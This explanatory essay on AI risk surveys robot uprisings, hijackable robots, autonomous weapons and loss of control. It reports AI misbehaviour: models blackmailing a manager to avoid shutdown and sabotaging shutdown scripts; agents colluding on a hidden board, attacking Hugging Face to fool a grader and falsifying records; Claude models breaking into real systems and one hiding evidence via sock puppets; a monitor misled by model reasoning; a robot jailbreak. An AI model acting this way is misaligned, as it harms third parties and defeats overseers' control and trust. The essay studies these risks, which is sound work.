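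It is possible to act remotely through other people, as gangs that recruit couriers online have shown. The tiger is a weaker example. People control tigers with fences, guns and vehicles as well as intelligence, and they made those tools by hand over many generations. Intelligence does not always bring control either, as the difficulty of eradicating viruses shows. An AI without a body would depend on machines it could operate through a network, or on human helpers, who might notice what was going on or stop cooperating. The risk of a robot uprising depends partly on how many robots there are and what they can do, which is a separate question from how much harm software could do by itself.

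### How many humanoid robots exist, and what can they do?

The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counted about 7,000 humanoid robots sold worldwide in 2025 for industrial and professional use, according to Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026). The figure covers human-like robots, with or without legs, that work autonomously in places designed for people, but excludes consumer and military models. For comparison, factories installed about 542,000 ordinary industrial robots in 2024, most of them arms that stay in one place.

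Counts for the first half of 2026 are far higher, but they vary. The lowest, in *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (Yu, 2026), is just over 22,000. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) cites a figure of nearly 25,000 from the market research firm IDC. The highest comes from the head of a Chinese industry group, who said China alone had shipped more than 40,000, or 97% of the world total. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) notes that the group did not disclose how it counted.

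Counts of humanoid robots vary somewhat depending on whether they cover robots built, shipped or sold. Unitree, one of the largest makers, built 5,716 humanoids in 2025, shipped 5,511 and booked 5,215 as sales. But even by the highest Chinese figures, manufacturers worldwide shipped fewer than 60,000 between January 2025 and June 2026, while the world's armed forces have more than 20 million members.

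Most of these robots do little useful work. Susanne Bieller, the federation's secretary general, told Reuters that many of the 2025 machines went to research institutions and to companies that use them to produce training data for AI. Carmakers were running trials with a few robots per plant, or a few dozen at most. At a Beijing conference in August, some robots picked items off moving conveyor belts and stacked boxes, while others danced. The Chinese maker UBTECH has had its robots sort, assemble and inspect parts on trial production lines. Robots have raced and boxed at China's robot games, but boxing at an organised event is much easier than fighting people in a street full of rubble.

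Batteries are another limit. In July 2026 UBTECH drew criticism because its new companion robot reportedly ran for only two to four hours. TechNode's *UBTECH says full-size humanoid robots typically run for only two to four* (2026) reports the company's reply that this was typical of full-size humanoids. A robot that worked around the clock would need six to twelve full charges a day. Defenders could stop most of an attacking force within an afternoon by cutting the electricity to its chargers.

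Engineers are trying to keep robots running for longer. Galbot, a company in Beijing, rates its S1 factory robot for up to eight hours of work, and the robot can change its own battery. *Galbot's S1 Robot Can Work for Up to 8 Hours* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that the battery manufacturer CATL already uses the S1 to pick and carry materials on its production lines. CATL is Galbot's partner, so the performance figures come from companies that want to promote the robot. Swapping batteries is the most practical remedy for now, according to an industry report in Yicai's *人形机器人现“电量焦虑” 行业正在积极探索换电等不同路线* (2026). Solid-state batteries, which use a solid instead of the usual liquid inside the cell, could store more energy in the same space, but mass production is still some way off. They also cost about four times as much to make, according to *The 8-Hour challenge* (Amir, 2026).

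A robot army would also need spare parts and somebody to fit them. Humanoid robots depend on mines, chip factories, motor makers and power stations, all of which are run by people. Rebel robots would have to keep these going while at war with the people who run them, or win before their own parts wore out. In Karel Čapek's play R.U.R., the robots win their war but then don't know how to make more robots.

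The limit on robot numbers is easing fastest. Bank of America's researchers expect manufacturers to ship 90,000 humanoids in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030. Robots are also becoming more skilled, and Erdil forecasts that they will fold laundry at roughly human speed next year. Battery life is growing more slowly, though it matters less in a factory where empty batteries can be swapped for charged ones. Robots' dependence on people has barely changed. The S1 already carries materials at a company that makes batteries, but that is a long way from running the plant, repairing its machines and supplying it with chips.

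As of December 2026, a robot uprising is a myth. It would require a robot army, which does not exist, and the robots would have to supply and repair themselves without people. The shortage of robots may end by the early 2030s, so an uprising could become a realistic fear if robots also learn to run the factories and power stations they depend on.

### Robots that people can hijack

A robot can be dangerous without rebelling if a stranger can take control of it. In 2024 hackers got into robot vacuum cleaners in several American homes, drove them around and shouted racist abuse through their speakers. In 2025 security researchers showed that a flaw in several Unitree models let anyone within Bluetooth range take full control of a robot, and that one compromised robot could spread the attack to others nearby. Robots that take instructions through a language model can also be manipulated by how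 those instructions are worded. In 2024 University of Pennsylvania researchers got such robots to do things their makers had tried to prevent, such as carrying a mock bomb to a target.

A machine that lifts 50 kilograms can do much more damage than a vacuum cleaner. Robots of the same model run the same software, so one flaw may expose thousands of them to attack at once. This fear meets every test of a serious one because the steps are clear, attackers have the necessary abilities, and small cases have already happened. The remedies are familiar from other computers and include fixing software flaws promptly and fitting a switch that cuts the power whatever the software is doing.

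### Weapons that choose their own targets

Autonomous weapons come closest to the robots of *The Terminator*, although few of them look human. The UN defines them as weapons that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. People still decide whether to build them, where to send them and what kind of target they should look for, but the machine picks the particular target and the moment. If such a weapon kills civilians, the cause is either misuse or error, rather than a revolt by the machine.

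Some weapons of this kind are decades old. Since around 1980 the US Navy has used a ship's gun, the Phalanx, that can detect an incoming missile and fire at it automatically, because a human gunner would often be too slow. Israel's Harpy, from the 1990s, flies over an area until it detects an enemy radar and then dives into it. These weapons target missiles and radars, which are much easier to recognise than an enemy soldier among civilians, but even easy targets can be misidentified. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries operating largely automatically shot down one British and one American aircraft, killing three airmen.

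The best-known report of an autonomous attack on people comes from Libya. In 2021 a panel of UN experts wrote that government-aligned forces had used drones, including the Turkish-made Kargu-2, to hunt down retreating fighters in 2020. The panel described weapons that could attack without a data link to an operator, but it did not establish that a Kargu-2 had chosen its target unaided or killed anyone. The manufacturer said the drone could not attack until an operator pressed a button.

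The evidence from Ukraine is stronger, but for a more limited kind of autonomy. Both sides use attack drones whose software can follow a target over the last stretch after a pilot has selected it, so jamming the radio link at that point no longer saves the target. A person still chooses the target, but armies have a strong incentive to leave more of that choice to software, because drones that can find their own targets need no radio link and one operator can launch many of them. Outsiders can rarely tell from the wreckage how much of the targeting the software did.

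### Should governments ban them?

Most governments want binding rules on autonomous weapons. On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). The main negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that already bans or restricts several kinds of weapon. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries led the push for a binding agreement at the treaty's review conference in Geneva in November. In *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of such an agreement, though some may only have been open to the idea.

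The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The convention works by consensus, so a few opponents can block a decision, and the United States and Russia were among those that blocked this one. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the members instead gave a group of government experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. The members will decide afterwards whether to make it binding. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called this a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome and repeated its call for binding rules that keep meaningful human control over the use of force.

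Supporters of a ban argue that the laws of war assume a person who can judge a situation and answer for the decision. A program can mistake a farmer with a spade for a soldier with a rifle, and a court cannot punish a program. The commander may not have foreseen the mistake, and the programmer may not have known where the program would be used. Supporters also worry that a government or militia with enough cheap drones could kill a great many people without needing many soldiers willing to do it. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned before the conference that delay leaves civilians exposed while the technology advances.

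Russia argues that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons. An attacker must distinguish civilians from fighters whatever the weapon, and a commander who releases a drone that cannot do so is already breaking the law. The United States prefers voluntary norms. Some opponents of a ban also make a humanitarian case. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that a machine feels no fear or anger and need not shoot first to protect itself, so it might one day spare more civilians than frightened soldiers do. Opponents also argue that a ban would bind only the states that obeyed it, and that inspectors could not easily enforce it because the same drone can be legal or illegal depending on its software, which its owner can change in minutes.

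Arkin's argument depends on recognition that works in the chaos of a real battle, and armies have published little evidence that it does. The difficulty of verification is a stronger objection to a total ban than to narrower rules, such as a ban on weapons that target people. Members of the same convention have already agreed on limits once, in 1995, when they banned laser weapons designed to blind people before any army had used them widely. Autonomous weapons will be harder to stop, because armies at war already find partial autonomy very useful.

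This fear is serious as of December 2026. Weapons with the necessary abilities exist, states are using closely related ones in war, and older automatic systems have already killed the wrong people.

### Three false alarms

False reports of a machine revolt have spread several times. In 2017 newspapers reported that Facebook had shut down two chatbots after they invented their own language. Facebook's researchers had been teaching the bots to bargain with each other over books, hats and balls. The bots first learned from human negotiations and then practised on each other. They scored points for good deals but not for proper English, so they drifted into a shorthand that repeated phrases like "to me" many times. The researchers wanted bots that could bargain with people, so they changed the training to keep the language readable, and did not panic or shut the bots down.

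In 2023 many outlets reported that an AI-controlled American military drone had killed its operator in a simulation. The story came from a talk in London by Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who was in charge of AI testing for the US Air Force. In Hamilton's account, the drone earned points for destroying missile sites, and it killed the operator because the operator sometimes told it not to attack. When its trainers taught it that this was wrong, it destroyed the communications tower the operator used to give it orders. The Air Force denied running any such simulation. Hamilton then said that he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment, though he still considered the outcome plausible.

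To see why, suppose the drone gets 10 points for each site, and the operator vetoes four attacks out of ten. An obedient drone scores 60 points, and one that kills the operator scores 100. A penalty of 50 points for killing the operator cuts that score to 50, which makes obedience the better choice, but a drone that destroys the tower still gets 100. The news reports were wrong about the event, but the design problem is real. A drone could behave this way without anger if its score were badly designed and it were able to find the loophole.

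Moltbook, an online forum that its founder meant for AI agents only, with people as spectators, launched in January 2026. Within days, screenshots were circulating in which agents founded a religion and called for a private language that humans could not read. Some readers took this for the start of a machine society. The security firm Wiz then examined the site's database and found about 17,000 people behind its 1.5 million registered agents. Nothing prevented a person from posting as an agent, so readers could not tell which of the alarming messages a machine had written. Those that did come from agents were weak evidence of a plot, since the models had learned from a great deal of science fiction and the agents' owners could tell them what to post. Wiz also found a more ordinary danger, which was that anyone who knew where to look could open the database and find keys that would have let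 them take over any agent on the site.

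## Could AI software escape human control?

People could lose control of AI software briefly, as when an agent attacks a company for several days before the agent's makers notice, or permanently. Paul Christiano, the researcher who gave a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence within a year, uses "AI takeover" to mean a permanent loss of control. In a November 2026 lecture in Toronto, quoted in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and decide what happens on Earth, much as people do today. Anyone who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military.

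### Why a system without malice might resist correction

Developers train an agent by setting it tasks and having an automatic grader score the results. Training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, which is usually but not always what the developers wanted. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a model learns to score well without doing the task as intended. OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed, but that some still slip through (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

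People can manage a system that pursues the wrong goal as long as they can correct it. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that such a system might resist correction. He imagined a robot built only to play chess well. It would resist being switched off, because it could not win games while it was off. It would also have reason to acquire more computing power and to stop people from changing its goal. Omohundro expected advanced systems of almost any design to behave like this unless their designers deliberately prevented it.

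Nick Bostrom developed the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. He also argued that very different final goals lead to the same *instrumental goals*, such as staying switched on and gaining resources, because these help with almost anything else. His best-known illustration is an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. If it were powerful enough, it would prevent people from switching it off and turn everything within reach into paperclips, including what people need to live.

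*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) traces how these ideas lead to loss of control. People put a system to work and find that it isn't doing what they meant. When they try to change its goal or shut it down, it resists, because either would stop it from reaching its current goal. If it is much more capable than they are, they fail to stop it. In the usual version of the argument, it becomes that capable through an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI improves AI, the improved AI is better at making further improvements, and the cycle speeds up. The mathematician I. J. Good described this possibility in 1965.

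Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, rejects a central step in the argument, the claim that a superintelligent system would not care about human values such as not killing everyone. Her objection has some force against the older arguments, which predate today's chatbots and assume a machine with one fixed goal that was never taught human norms. Models trained on human writing absorb many of those norms. But an agent can state a norm correctly and still break it, as several did in 2026.

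### What a 2021 theorem proves

Alexander Turner and colleagues expressed part of the argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). Suppose an agent can either let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If nobody knows the agent's goal, each of the four outcomes is equally likely to suit it best, so staying on is the better choice for three out of four possible goals. If staying on leaves *n* outcomes to choose from, the fraction is *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 90% for nine outcomes and 99% for 99.

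The theorem covers much more complicated cases, in which an agent makes many choices in a row. It requires a kind of symmetry between two choices. Roughly, everything the agent could do after the first must have a matching copy among the things it could do after the second, and the second must also leave it some extra options. When that holds, the second choice is better for most goals because it keeps more options open.

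The proof assumes that the agent knows its environment completely and always finds the best course of action. It also treats all goals alike, whereas developers choose goals on purpose and can reward an agent for accepting shutdown. The paper warns that trained systems rarely act optimally, and that its results do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. "Power" in the theorem means having options, which is very different from ruling over people. The result is still a useful warning to designers, because it suggests that most goals do not make an agent willing to be switched off, so designers have to add that willingness.

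### Blackmail at a fictional company

Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment* tested whether models would act on instrumental goals. Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave 16 models from several companies the job of handling email at an invented firm. The emails revealed that a manager was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. In many runs the model threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

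The researchers had written the scenario so that blackmail was the obvious way out, and they knew of no such blackmail in real use. The percentages therefore show what models could do when they had few other options, not how often agents blackmail people. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the manager in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation seemed real, but in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was probably in a test.

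In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compared research of this kind to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language, when researchers hoping for a breakthrough read too much into a few striking anecdotes. They argued that many studies of AI "scheming" lack proper control conditions and a clear theory, and describe a program's output in words like "want" and "pretend" that assume what the study should be testing. Several of them worked at the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models for dangerous abilities, so they were unlikely to dismiss AI risk. A model trained on thousands of thrillers may just be continuing a familiar plot when it responds to emails about an affair and a deadline. This explanation is only partly reassuring, because an agent with access to a real inbox could do the same.

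Whether an AI model resists shutdown in a test can depend on how its instructions are worded. In 2025 the organisation Palisade Research reported that OpenAI's o3 model had sabotaged a shutdown procedure in 7 of 100 runs, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. Researchers at Google DeepMind repeated the test with instructions that explicitly put shutdown ahead of finishing the task, and the sabotage stopped. The model had probably been confused by two conflicting orders rather than trying to survive. Palisade later found that some models still sabotaged shutdown when given clearer instructions.

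### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI had tens of thousands of agents working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills. It had loosened the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking to see what the agents could do. The agents were supposed to work separately, but *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated on an unauthorised message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 went on to attack the computers of Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models and data. Two of the investigators work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

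Many of the agents had impossible tasks. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets cannot be broken in the way the test requires. The agents already knew how to produce the right answers, but they expected an automatic grader to reject improperly obtained ones. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the grader, although early reports said they wanted to steal the answers.

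Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main phase quickly joined the attack. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised it as unethical and outside their task. They joined because it would help the group's cheating and because they tended to help their "peers". Some ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, so that others could learn from the results. This looks more like a trained habit of cooperation taken too far than like self-protection, and OpenAI had trained its agents to work with others in some situations. But the agents did pursue other instrumental goals, such as access and information.

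At least a fifth of the agents studied showed interest in falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7% falsified them in small trials. In every case the investigators saw, the agents were trying to deceive the automatic grader, not people.

The damage was modest. According to Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, Hugging Face said the intruder had reached several credentials and a limited set of internal data, and that it had found no sign of tampering with its public models. It was more worrying that OpenAI did not know about its own role. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. Forlini reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI did not find evidence that its agents were responsible until 20 July.

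Experts disagree about whether the agents were "rogue". Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, says they were not, because OpenAI set them a task and they cheated at it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, says the word fits if it means going far beyond what OpenAI intended, but not if it implies that the models had developed malicious goals of their own.

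The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them very long. They left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and could not rule out that it had misled them. They did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. In *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026), researchers say that better security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot, and possibly the last one.

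Earlier, in May 2026, METR had published a report on agents that AI companies use internally, based on information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to The Decoder, the report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including some in which they tried to hide what they had done.

### Anthropic's own incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems, and the company added a fourth in September. In all four, the model had been told it had no internet access, but a mistake in setting up the test environment had left it connected.

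| Model | Damage | Did it stop on its own? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Took credentials from a real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of its data | No |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour, then entered a security company's systems | No |
| Internal research model | Broke into one company's application | Yes, after concluding that the target was real |
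| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems | Not yet studied in depth |

In July Anthropic considered these incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because the models wrote that they believed they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that judgement and said it should not have relied so heavily on the models' statements. It had rerun the Mythos 5 incident from various points, with stronger hints that the environment was real. The model acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks.

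It also found limits to the misbehaviour, as each model had worked alone, stuck to the exercise it had been set and made no attempt to hide what it was doing. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. Anthropic was examining its own product, which is a reason for caution, and METR has agreed to investigate independently.

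In a separate case that looks worse, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Christiano, speaking in Toronto, said the agent had posted malicious code, hidden the evidence from the software's maintainer, and invented a fake user to argue that its request was reasonable. Anthropic had not completed its own assessment of the case by September.

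These incidents support the first half of the argument about instrumental goals much better than the second. Agents pursued results well past the limits people had set, and some deceived people or tampered with records. No agent in these incidents is known to have fought off an attempt to shut it down.

### Warnings from inside the industry

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had long warned about AI while building it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons why he now wants the industry to slow down. The first is that AI has been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its successors. The second is the attack on Hugging Face. He thinks a group of agents with the same flaws but greater abilities could have caused a catastrophe. He fears that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the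 whole internet with a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei proposes that each leading company give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and that governments seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic has committed to the first step. He does not propose to stop training models. In 2023, he thought a pause made little sense because the models of the time were too primitive to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

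Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training chatbots on people's ratings, recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but says he speaks only for himself. In an interview (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he put the risk of a takeover in the next year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers press ahead at full speed. He said in Toronto that if they do, the risk over three years is roughly 50%. His main short-term concern is that companies are automating AI research.

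Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, summarises Christiano's scenario, in which agents inside an AI company gain effective control of it and copy themselves to computers elsewhere. Billions of copies take over the systems that run on the internet and then overthrow the US government. Christiano wants companies to stop improving their training methods until they can protect them from thieves. Otherwise, a rival might steal the work of a company that slowed down for safety and race ahead. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano thinks this protection would take perhaps 6 to 12 months to put in place, and that he admits few people share his view.

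### What the sceptics dispute

Sauvik Das, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies AI and cybersecurity, told ABC11 (*What are the top threats posed by AI*, 2026) that he had not yet seen a compelling argument for how an existential catastrophe could happen. He pointed out that more capable models need more chips and more high-quality data, both of which are scarce, and saw no plausible way for a model to improve itself beyond human control. But he thinks it more plausible that somebody will use AI to make a biological weapon.

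Christiano's scenario, which came two months later, at least provides the account that had been demanded. Its plausibility depends on steps that nobody has seen happen, such as agents taking over the company that runs them. Das is right that chips are scarce, but better methods get more out of the same chips, so scarcity alone does not determine how fast AI can improve.

In the debate that Patel hosted, Ege Erdil, who works at Google DeepMind, said he disagreed with Christiano and Kokotajlo mainly over whether AI could speed up AI research enormously without more chips or more real-world data. He thinks the evidence that it could is weak and that it is too early to pause. Kokotajlo expects companies to fully automate AI research within a few years, and thinks it slightly more likely than not that this will happen in 2027. He believes people will then probably lose control unless they slow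 the companies down a great deal. He and Erdil also disagree about how reassuring it is that today's models are mostly friendly.

The risk of an AI takeover depends heavily on how likely superintelligence is to arrive soon. Suppose superintelligence would have a 30% chance of leading to a takeover. If the chance of it arriving within three years is 15%, the middle of the 10% to 20% range Erdil gives for a rapid burst of self-improvement, the chance of a takeover this way is 4.5%. If the chance of it arriving in that time is 60%, the chance of a takeover rises to 18%. The 30% is invented, and many sceptics would put it far lower. But someone who accepts it cannot dismiss the risk by expecting slower progress, and Erdil and Kokotajlo agree that either of their estimates calls for serious planning.

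Evidence about existing models is less alarming than the forecasts. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had in mid-July was low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR had unusually good access to private data, but its verdict covers only one company's models at one date.

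### Why experts' estimates differ

In the largest survey of AI researchers on this subject, conducted in late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers how likely advances in AI were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median estimate, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), was 5%. When the question specified that the cause would be people's inability to control advanced AI, the median was 10%. The second figure should be no higher than the first, since losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such a disaster. Different researchers answered the two questions, but the samples were large, so the gap suggests that many gave rough impressions rather than considered estimates.

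Some of the disagreement may come from unfamiliarity with the arguments. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for a 2025 paper and found that they tended to see AI either as a tool that people can control or as an agent that people may be unable to control. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that different goals lead to the same intermediate goals, and the least worried experts were the least familiar with such concepts. People who already worry are more likely to read about AI safety, so this does not show that learning about these concepts makes people worry.

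The Forecasting Research Institute had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics study each other's arguments for eight weeks, but the two groups still disagreed widely. The worried group's final median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Both groups expected very powerful AI eventually, but the sceptics thought it would take longer to arrive and to change the world, and that people would adapt along the way. The sceptics also wanted more evidence before accepting an extreme claim, while the worried group thought that building something more capable than people was reason enough for concern.

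Nobody has built a superintelligence, so there are no past cases from which to estimate how likely a catastrophe is. The surveys also predate the incidents of 2026 and the leap in AI's mathematical abilities, so they are a poor guide to what experts think now. The estimates suggest that concern about a catastrophe is not limited to a fringe, but they don't prove that one will happen.

### "We could just switch it off"

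The most natural reply to these warnings is that people can switch the system off, and for most AI systems that is correct. It works if the system runs in a known place, somebody with the authority to act notices the problem in time, and the system cannot interfere. A bank that finds its AI agent making strange payments can cut off the agent's access. The largest models also need specialised computers in big data centres, which use a lot of electricity and are hard to hide.

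OpenAI could have stopped its agents at any time in July if it had known what they were doing. The attack lasted for days because nobody was looking in the right place. Speed makes this problem worse. The package that Mythos 5 published was online for only about an hour before the registry's security systems automatically removed it, but 15 computers had already run it.

Copies make an AI system harder to stop, because a model is a set of files, and a copy on another computer keeps running after somebody switches off the original. If people have a 99% chance of stopping each copy, and the copies are independent, they have a 37% chance of stopping all of 100 copies and less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of stopping all of 1,200. But if all the copies run in the same data centre, one switch can stop them all. The risk therefore depends on whether a system can spread to computers that its owners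 do not control, which is why Amodei worries about botnets and Christiano about security.

Dependence on AI also makes it harder to shut down, even if no system resists. The more work people hand over to AI, the more disruption a shutdown would cause. People could switch off the electricity grid, but they hardly ever consider it because so much depends on it. Similarly, a hospital that uses AI to schedule operations, order drugs and read scans could turn it off, but patients might suffer, and managers would hesitate until they were sure that something was wrong.

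Some researchers have looked for designs that would make a machine willing to be switched off. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, showed that a machine has a reason to let people switch it off if it is unsure what they want. Suppose its plan has a 60% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 40% chance of doing 10 units of harm. If it goes ahead without asking, the expected benefit is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it lets a person stop the plan whenever it would be harmful, the expected benefit is 0.6 × 10 = 6. The advantage disappears if the machine is certain of its judgement, or if the person often makes mistakes. Nobody yet knows how to give a large model this kind of uncertainty reliably, and Mythos 5 became too sure of the wrong conclusion.

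### Are people the real problem?

Swoboda and colleagues count the "argument from human frailty" among the most popular replies to fears of extinction. The argument is usually that AI has no ambitions and the danger comes from the careless or malicious people who build and use it. The 2026 incidents give this view some support. OpenAI's staff chose to run powerful agents with weakened safeguards and poor monitoring, and a human mistake left Anthropic's test environment open to the internet.

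But human carelessness was only one cause, and the agents' behaviour was another. A less reckless model would have done no harm in the same badly configured test, as the research model partly showed when it stopped. If people are prone to such mistakes, they will also keep making them, which is a reason to expect more incidents. Pointing to human error helps in deciding what to fix first, since a test environment is often easier to fix than a model, but it is no reason to think that AI is safe.

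The "checkpoints for intervention" argument is more hopeful. People could intervene before a catastrophe when they design, train, test, release, monitor or shut down a system. If these six checkpoints were independent and each missed a dangerous system 20% of the time, all six would miss it only 0.006% of the time.

Several safeguards failed together in 2026. Anthropic's pre-release tests gave no warning of behaviour this serious, and neither of the two affected organisations it first reached had noticed the intrusion. One of Anthropic's newer monitoring tools, tested later on the records, would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as simulated. The same bad reasoning misled both the model and the monitor, so they were not independent defences. A capable system that deliberately worked against its overseers could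 defeat several defences at once.

The later checkpoints did work, though. People found the intrusions, repaired the damage, published what had happened and changed their tests. Anthropic says its new monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably catch this kind of behaviour. This supports the sceptics' hope that people will learn from minor failures. But an intelligence explosion would leave little time to learn, and companies racing each other may be reluctant to use the time they have.

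As of December 2026, loss of control is a serious fear. AI agents have already escaped their makers' control for days, and the steps to something worse can be described in enough detail to debate. A permanent takeover would require AI that can outwit its makers and keep itself running on computers they do not control, and nobody has yet observed either ability. Christiano fears that a takeover is likely within a year, but it could remain improbable for much longer. The timing depends mostly on how quickly AI can improve itself, and there is still little evidence on that.

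## Would intelligent machines keep people as pets?

For more than fifty years, people have repeated a milder version of the machine takeover story, in which the machines keep humans as pets instead of killing them. Everyone has food and shelter, but people no longer decide what happens to them.

### Where the image comes from

The best-known source of this idea is Darrach's *Shaky, the first electronic person*, published in *Life* magazine on 20 November 1970. It describes a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute and quotes Marvin Minsky of MIT, one of the founders of AI research, as saying of computers, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." According to the article, Minsky also said that once computers had control, people might never get it back and would survive only as long as the computers allowed it.

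In context, the remark is about dependence. The article predicts that doctors, economic planners, generals and diplomats will hand more decisions to computers because computers are faster and cheaper. Engineers could program a computer to check whether its decisions were good for people, but a computer that wrote its own programs might override the check. Darrach notes that this would not require "computer malice". Minsky also doubts that people could just unplug such a machine, and compares switching off a system that runs a country's economy to cutting off the country's food supply.

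Minsky may never have said any of this. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied old AI forecasts for the funding organisation Open Philanthropy, gives several reasons to distrust the article. It misspells the name of the robot Shakey and calls Alan Turing "Ronald". It also says the robot could explore the moon for months, though it could barely get down a straight corridor. Bert Raphael, who helped lead the project, said that many of the quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Minsky wrote a long denial of the quotations attributed to him, and later said that one of them, a forecast of human-level AI within three to eight years, was "made up". None of the denials Muehlhauser cites mentions the pets line, so it could be genuine, but writers who quote it as Minsky's own words are relying on an unreliable article.

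*Apple's co-founder* (Snyder, 2015) reports that Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, warned the scientist Neil deGrasse Tyson that superintelligent robots would treat people like "pet Labradors". Steve Wozniak, who founded Apple with Steve Jobs, used the same comparison as reassurance. He had feared that computers would replace people, but at a conference in Austin in June 2015 he said that he had got over it, and that machines would not have the ability for hundreds of years anyway. ITPro's *Steve Wozniak says humans will become robot pets* quotes him as saying that people want to be "the family pet and be taken care of all the time". He had started feeding his dog steak and chicken every night because he wanted to treat others as he would like them to treat him.

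Wozniak thought that clever machines would realise they needed people and had to preserve nature, which includes people. The first point holds only as long as machines cannot supply and repair themselves. The second assumes that intelligence brings a wish to conserve things. People understand ecology better than any other animal, yet they have driven many species to extinction.

### Would a machine want a pet?

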